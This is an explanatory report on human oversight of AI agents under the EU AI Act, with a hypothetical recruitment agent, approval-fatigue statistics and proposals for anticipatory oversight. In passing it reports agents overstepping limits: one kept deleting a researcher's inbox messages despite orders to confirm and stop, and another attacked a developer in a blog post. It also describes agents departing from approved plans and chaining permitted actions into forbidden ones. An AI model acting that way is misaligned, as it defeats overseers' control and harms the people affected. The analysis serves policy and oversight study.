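The name alone is not enough. The lamp shop's official overseer, for example, can't stop the agent. If the agent were high-risk, the software firm might have met its duty by providing a stop function, but the shop would have failed in its own duty by appointing an overseer without the authority to use it.

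Human oversight requires someone with control of the agent, but that person can do it well without anyone else knowing who they are. An anonymous hobbyist who reads every post before the agent publishes it is overseeing that agent closely. When oversight is a legal duty, however, an authority must also be able to find the person who has that duty, because otherwise it cannot tell a careful hobbyist from a careless one.

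A second objection is that the law doesn't need an identity procedure because who counts as the "deployer" depends on who uses the agent, whatever a platform has on record. The advantage is that a company can't shed its duties by persuading somebody else to claim its agent, and a person who claims an agent without using it doesn't become its deployer. But an authority that doesn't already know who uses the agent still has to collect evidence, such as billing records or a vendor's logs.

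Providers are easier to find than deployers. The European Commission explains that providers must put their contact details on a high-risk system or its documents and register it in an EU database. Article 26 refers to registration duties for deployers that are public authorities, but it has no equivalent for private companies. If a software firm sold the product, an authority could ask the firm for its customer list, but there may be no firm to ask if someone built the agent from free parts and never declared it.

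The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for AI, must also already know which company to investigate before it can use its powers under the 2026 amending law. For the systems it supervises, it may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also fine companies and add daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover.

### An agent that screens job applicants

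Screening applicants is one of the clearest high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include systems that score, rank or shortlist candidates, or filter their applications. If the lamp shop buys a recruitment agent for this, the software firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

Suppose the agent scores 155 applications, passes the best five to the shop's manager and rejects the others. Although the manager makes the final choice, the agent can still be high-risk, because under the draft guidelines human involvement "has no effect on the classification". In one of the guidelines' examples, recruiters can override a system's rankings, but the system is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decision. In another, a human formally reviews every background check, although candidates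 the system has flagged may drop out before anyone opens their file.

The guidelines allow exemptions for minor tasks, such as preparatory work. A tool that only converts CVs into another file format may qualify. But a provider can't get an exemption just by adding a human reviewer. Systems that profile people, by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, can't be exempt.

The shop couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the work between agents either. Suppose it used one agent to convert the CVs, another to summarise them, a third to score them and a fourth to write the emails. Under the draft, these count as one system if they jointly influence the decision, and this explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. The overseer therefore has to understand and be able to stop the whole combination, which may include parts from several suppliers.

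Suppose the shop appoints its personnel manager as overseer. After the agent has sent 60 of the 150 rejections, she notices that it has marked down everyone who took parental leave. Pausing the agent saves the remaining 90 applicants from an automatic rejection. Reversing the first 60 takes more work because the emails are already out. She needs a record of who received one, permission to reopen the applications and the authority to delay the hiring. If she has to ask the technician for access, the agent may send another dozen rejections while she waits.

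The applicants know whose agent it is because they applied to the shop, but not everyone such systems evaluate knows this. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment agency's tool that searches social media for suitable candidates. Someone it finds, scores and leaves off the shortlist may never have heard of the agency, so the deployer's duty to inform people matters much more to them than to the shop's applicants.

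The roles change if the shop doesn't buy a recruitment product and an employee instead tells its general assistant agent to sift the CVs. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as this, or by using a general-purpose tool for one. The shop would then have to design the oversight measures itself, write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the rules, and register it. That is a lot for a small shop to take on because of one instruction, which the manager might not even know about.

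Under the amended Article 25, the software firm would stop being the provider of that system. It would normally have to help the shop with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Firms that sell general-purpose agents have an obvious reason to write this ban into their terms. The shop could then be responsible for an agent whose inner workings it can't examine.

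### An agent that posts for its owner

A hobbyist's agent might run on a home computer, post on Moltbook and propose changes to free software projects. Such an agent would resemble the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

Article 14 doesn't apply to the hobbyist's agent, because posting and writing code are not purposes in Annex III. The hobbyist probably isn't a deployer either, since the definition leaves out personal non-professional activity. A separate provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes the deployer duties of natural persons whose use is "purely" personal and non-professional. The two reasons are independent, which gives four possible cases:

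| Who uses the agent | For a high-risk purpose | For another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A company or professional | The provider must make oversight possible and the deployer must assign an overseer | No duty under Articles 14 and 26 |
| A private person, for personal reasons | The provider must make oversight possible, but no deployer has to assign an overseer | No duty under Articles 14 and 26 |

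A marketing agent that posts for the lamp shop belongs in the top right cell. Even if everyone knows that the shop is its deployer, Article 26 doesn't require the shop to appoint an overseer.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a recruitment agent has to supply a working stop function. But if a parent subscribes to the agent to rank applicants for a babysitting job, and that use counts as personal, the Act doesn't require anyone to be ready to use the stop function.

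What counts as personal isn't always clear. The hobbyist might earn a little from advertising, or use the agent's contributions to attract freelance work. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this exclusion among the definitional boundaries that need careful interpretation. The word "purely" suggests that mixed use falls outside the exclusion, but the hobbyist can't be sure from the text alone.

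On a literal reading of the definitions on the European Commission's page, a hobbyist who builds an agent could be its provider even though they are excluded as its deployer. The definition of "provider" has no exception for personal use, and putting a system into service can include supplying it for one's own use. This makes no difference under Article 14 as long as the agent only posts online, but it could matter if the hobbyist used it for something on the high-risk list.

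Free software has its own exemption, which doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems subject to the Act's transparency rules. Those rules, in Article 50, have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. They can help someone find out that they are dealing with an AI, but Shambaugh already knew that and needed the name of the person running it.

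Most agents probably fall outside the high-risk rules. When the European Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate covered AI systems in general and predates today's agents, but most of what people use agents for, such as shopping, coding and posting, isn't on the high-risk list.

Sorting systems by purpose works less well for agents than for CV scanners. Someone assessing the matplotlib agent by its purpose would have looked only at its code changes and not expected the blog post. There are still good reasons not to make every hobbyist appoint an overseer. The hobbyist is usually the only candidate, and a register of private agents would create the same privacy problems as any real-name scheme.

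### Dates, guidelines and standards

Articles 12, 14 and 26 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but didn't change their wording. It gives late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two new starting dates:

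| Systems | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties apply to systems already on the market on these dates only once their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a firm sells the first copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027, later copies of the same design get the same treatment. This could leave some agents outside the rules for years. Replacing an agent's language model can change the agent's behaviour a great deal, but it is unclear whether this counts as a significant change in design.

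The guidance is unfinished. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. They help a company decide whether its agent is high-risk but don't explain how to oversee it. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, lists separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements among the Commission's plans for 2026. The amending law also asks for guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26. Those guidelines would be a good place to explain what "authority" means when a supplier holds some of the controls.

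Technical standards are meant to supply more detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, announces a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, with comments due by 7 October 2026. According to DIN, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will therefore probably be more useful to the software firm than to a shop choosing an overseer.

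CEN-CENELEC sent out a separate draft on logging for comment in May (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this draft nor the related international standard was final.

### Oversight compared with approval

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations can take cues from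 the GDPR when they plan oversight.

If the lamp shop's manager genuinely considers each application before rejecting it, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. The screening agent is still high-risk under the AI Act, however, and the shop still needs an overseer who can stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act is about someone watching the system across all 155 applications, whereas the GDPR protects an individual applicant against a particular decision. Watching all the applications matters because a pattern such as the one with parental leave is hard to see in a single file.

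The GDPR is stricter about disclosing identity. The organisation responsible for processing personal data must normally tell people who it is and how to contact it, so a rejected applicant knows whom to approach. But the GDPR also excludes purely personal and household activity, so some privately used agents fall outside both laws.

An approval step is also weak evidence of oversight. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU-hosted forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove the override happened but not what the clinician saw on screen or which model version made the recommendation. The general logging rule in Article 12 doesn't explicitly require either. A deployer that wants to defend its overseer's decisions would benefit from recording both, with the overseer's name.

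NIST's ten principles for agent identity call for a traceable identity and human intervention for any agent, whether it screens applicants or orders lamps. However, they are design guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking a law. Under the AI Act, the lamp shop must give its recruitment agent an overseer but doesn't have to give the agent an identity that outsiders can check. An agent built to NIST's principles would have such an identity, and an applicant or an authority could use it to find the shop even if a recruitment agency had sent the rejection.

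## When the named person cannot oversee the agent

A rejected applicant may trace the lamp shop's recruitment agent to the shop, and then to the personnel manager who oversees it, and find that the manager never had a realistic chance of noticing the problem. Although the records name the right person, oversight still fails if she knows too little about what the agent is doing, can't change it, or has no time to try.

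### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions, all of which an overseer has to meet:

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail in the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does, or its effects | Only the technician can stop the agent |
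| Epistemic access | They know enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it | The summary arrives on Friday, after Tuesday's order has shipped |
| Self-control | They can choose an action, stay attentive and follow through | Hundreds of dull requests make their mind wander |
| Fitting intentions | They want to reduce the risk | Their bonus depends on how many orders go out |

A person with good intentions still can't oversee a system effectively if another condition for oversight is missing. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't stay attentive.

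Instructions meant to control an agent can also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". As she watched, it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

### One person with forty agents

Suppose the lamp shop grows and makes its head of customer service the overseer of 40 agents. Each agent asks for approval six times an hour, so a request arrives every 15 seconds on average. The workload is the number of agents, times the requests per hour, times the minutes each request takes:

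| Time per request | Work that 40 agents create each hour | Agents one person could keep up with |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 hour | 40 |
| 30 seconds | 2 hours | 20 |
| 1 minute | 4 hours | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 8 hours | 5 |

The request rate is invented but not extreme. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approval prompts leave software developers with "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions to make a day. Two minutes is also a short time to check whether a customer is owed a refund. If anything, the last column is too generous, because it is calculated as if requests arrive evenly and the overseer does nothing else all day.

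Management researchers call the number of people one manager can supervise the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says researchers still have to establish the equivalent number for agents, and that it will probably depend on the task. Blycha and colleagues cite research that finds the oversight problem is most acute where work is easy to do and hard to verify. For example, an agent can write a plausible safety description of a lamp in seconds, but checking it means finding the manufacturer's test report.

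An overseer who falls behind has to decide which agents deserve attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing large numbers of agents as a problem of allocating attention, with rules for when an agent should interrupt a person. Without such rules, the easiest way to keep up is to approve requests without reading them. Reid and colleagues call this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warn that it can begin unnoticed long before anything fails.

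### What people do with approval requests

The most detailed usage figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask for approval before each action. Users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more critically, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

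Many users turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

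Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not risking their own projects, and the decline may partly reflect which of them reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. But even if developers were three times as attentive with their own code, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the overseer of 40 agents would receive about two dangerous requests in an eight-hour day. Someone who catches 13.6% of them would stop one roughly every four days.

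People did better in Yan's shorter experiment, in which 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and Yan's figures imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these. But participants had little time to tire over 18 requests, and they had good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions were ones they should block. A real overseer may see hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one.

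Paying attention isn't always enough, because the request may not show what the overseer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had automatically approved every request. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do anything. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often review works.

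Some evidence suggests that experienced users supervise differently, and perhaps no less. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for one developer at one screen, but nobody can watch 40 agents this way. The interruptions also don't show that users would notice a dangerous command, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections.

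### What an approval is worth afterwards

A hurried approval also causes problems in a later dispute. NIST warned in its August 2026 blog post that agents that ask for permission too often train people to click "allow" by reflex, and compared this to an attack in which a thief sends someone login requests until they accept one. Approvals given without thinking undermine the accountability and non-repudiation they were supposed to provide.

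In the lamp shop, the log might show that the head of customer service approved a disastrous order at 14:03, along with three other requests in the same minute. The shop can cite the log as proof that a human decided, but she can believably reply that nobody could have read all four requests in that time.

Overseers may also lose the knowledge they need over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) returns to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice people get and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. The paper recommends pausing deliberately at important points, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and maintaining their skills in the underlying work. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and doesn't test these remedies. Most of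 them would be expensive because they would reduce the number of agents each person can oversee.

Software can take over some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on several plans in August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Blycha and colleagues caution that AI agents that monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks. Article 14 also requires the overseer to be human, so a person still has to decide what the software may let through.

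### The overseer as scapegoat

Naming an overseer who can't do the job may be worse than naming nobody. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

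The lamp shop's personnel manager could be in this position if the shop blamed her for 60 unfair rejections she lacked the access to stop. For Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility. By that standard she isn't responsible for the rejections, although she might be at fault if she knew the job was impossible and told nobody.

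In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise companies and commentators who describe a system as having a "human in the loop". They compare the use of this phrase to greenwashing, because it reassures people without any evidence that the human makes a difference. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who found that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone.

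The paper is short and conceptual, but it suggests a sensible question for any deployer: what has the human's involvement changed? If an overseer has never reversed a decision, the agent may be excellent, or the overseer may not be checking its decisions. The deployer could find out which by planting a few known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did.

Naming someone is still useful, because a person who will have to explain what an agent did has a reason to lower its spending limit, run fewer agents or refuse to run one at all. This works only if they have the power to do those things, so it is better to name the manager who decides how many agents the shop runs than the employee who clicks "approve".

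The other reason is that victims need someone to turn to. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the person an agent works for owes an explanation to those it harms, even if that person did nothing wrong. The person owes this because they had the chance to take precautions. They may be to blame only if the explanation neither justifies nor excuses what happened. The provider can owe a full explanation too, so naming one person doesn't release the others from that duty.

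This is a good answer to the scapegoat problem in principle, because it separates answering for harm from taking the blame for it, but employers and angry customers may not make that distinction. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation, which is probably what the victim of a €4,000 mistake cares about most.

### Whether agents fit Article 14

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 has a deeper problem than too many agents and too little time, because it presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents at all. It assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions. But an automatic emergency stop works only if someone anticipated the condition that should trigger it, and an action can be reversed only if there is a safe state to return to.

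The point about triggers doesn't apply to a button that a person presses, since people can react to events nobody foresaw if they notice them in time. Reversal may also be possible more often than the argument implies. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight irreversible ones, and those could be the actions that matter.

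Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Baum and colleagues think the Act might require this, because Article 26 requires deployers to ensure they use a system according to its instructions. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a software firm could supply a good pause button and the lamp shop could legally appoint a competent overseer who never uses it.

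### Setting limits before the agent runs

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which the overseer does much of the work before the agent starts. They propose this partly because overseers get tired, and partly because an overseer can approve each action carefully and still miss a pattern. In their example, an agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each meeting it declines is reasonable to decline, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice.

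Under their proposal, she would first write what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the lamp shop's recruitment agent, it might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find five suitable candidates for a sales job |
| Boundaries | Use only the application, and don't search social media |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Time away from work to raise children doesn't count against anyone |
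| Triggers for involving a human | Stop after every 20 proposed rejections and wait for the personnel manager |

The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards, the overseer looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next run. With this agenda, the shop's personnel manager could have spotted the parental-leave problem before any of the 60 emails went out.

Fewer interruptions also make the overseer's workload more manageable. The 40 agents made 1,920 requests a day. If they asked only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, the overseer would get about 15 requests a day and could review them in half an hour at two minutes each. The share is probably higher for agents that buy things or write to customers, since nearly half of the actions Anthropic studied were in software engineering.

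Anticipatory oversight requires an agenda that includes the reasons behind its rules, so that the agent can handle exceptions. The overseer also needs records that a person can read. Baum and colleagues reject a system that produces a million justifications, because no human could get through them. Changes to the agenda must take effect before the agent repeats its mistake. Some limits must also be enforced outside the model, for example in the software that controls its access, in case the model does not follow them.

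Each stage can fail. The overseer may leave something important out of the agenda, the system may fail to turn it into a form the agent can follow, the agent may disobey it, or the records may go unread. Baum and colleagues hold the overseer answerable for a careless agenda or careless inspection, and the provider for a system that fails to carry out a reasonable agenda.

Yan's experiment suggests that people may struggle at the first stage. One group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who approved every action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was running. A human had approved 133 of the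 148 out-of-bounds actions that went through.

Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show exactly why the rules did worse. Participants also set their rules once, without the later inspection and revision that Baum and colleagues consider essential. But a company that introduces limits set in advance shouldn't assume that its overseers will use them to decide anything.

Even firm rules can miss combinations of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose the shop bans sending applicants' data to outsiders, but lets the recruitment agent save files in a shared folder and invite suppliers to that folder. The agent could break the ban by saving the data there and inviting a supplier. Approving a plan in advance, which NIST mentions as a way to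 reduce requests, has a related weakness because the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", paperwork that satisfies a regulator while changing nothing. Their account covers a single person supervising one or more agents, and doesn't yet extend to several overseers who share the work or to an organisation such as the lamp shop. This gap is serious because most deployers with duties under Article 26 are organisations.

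Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14, but they leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification of the system. If it did, the shop could legally become the system's provider by writing an agenda to supervise its agent properly.

They also doubt that present agents meet their requirements in any demanding sense, and conclude that companies should in that case postpone high-risk uses that depend on them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, arguing that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. For the lamp shop, waiting would mean reading the 155 applications itself, which at ten minutes each would take about 26 hours.
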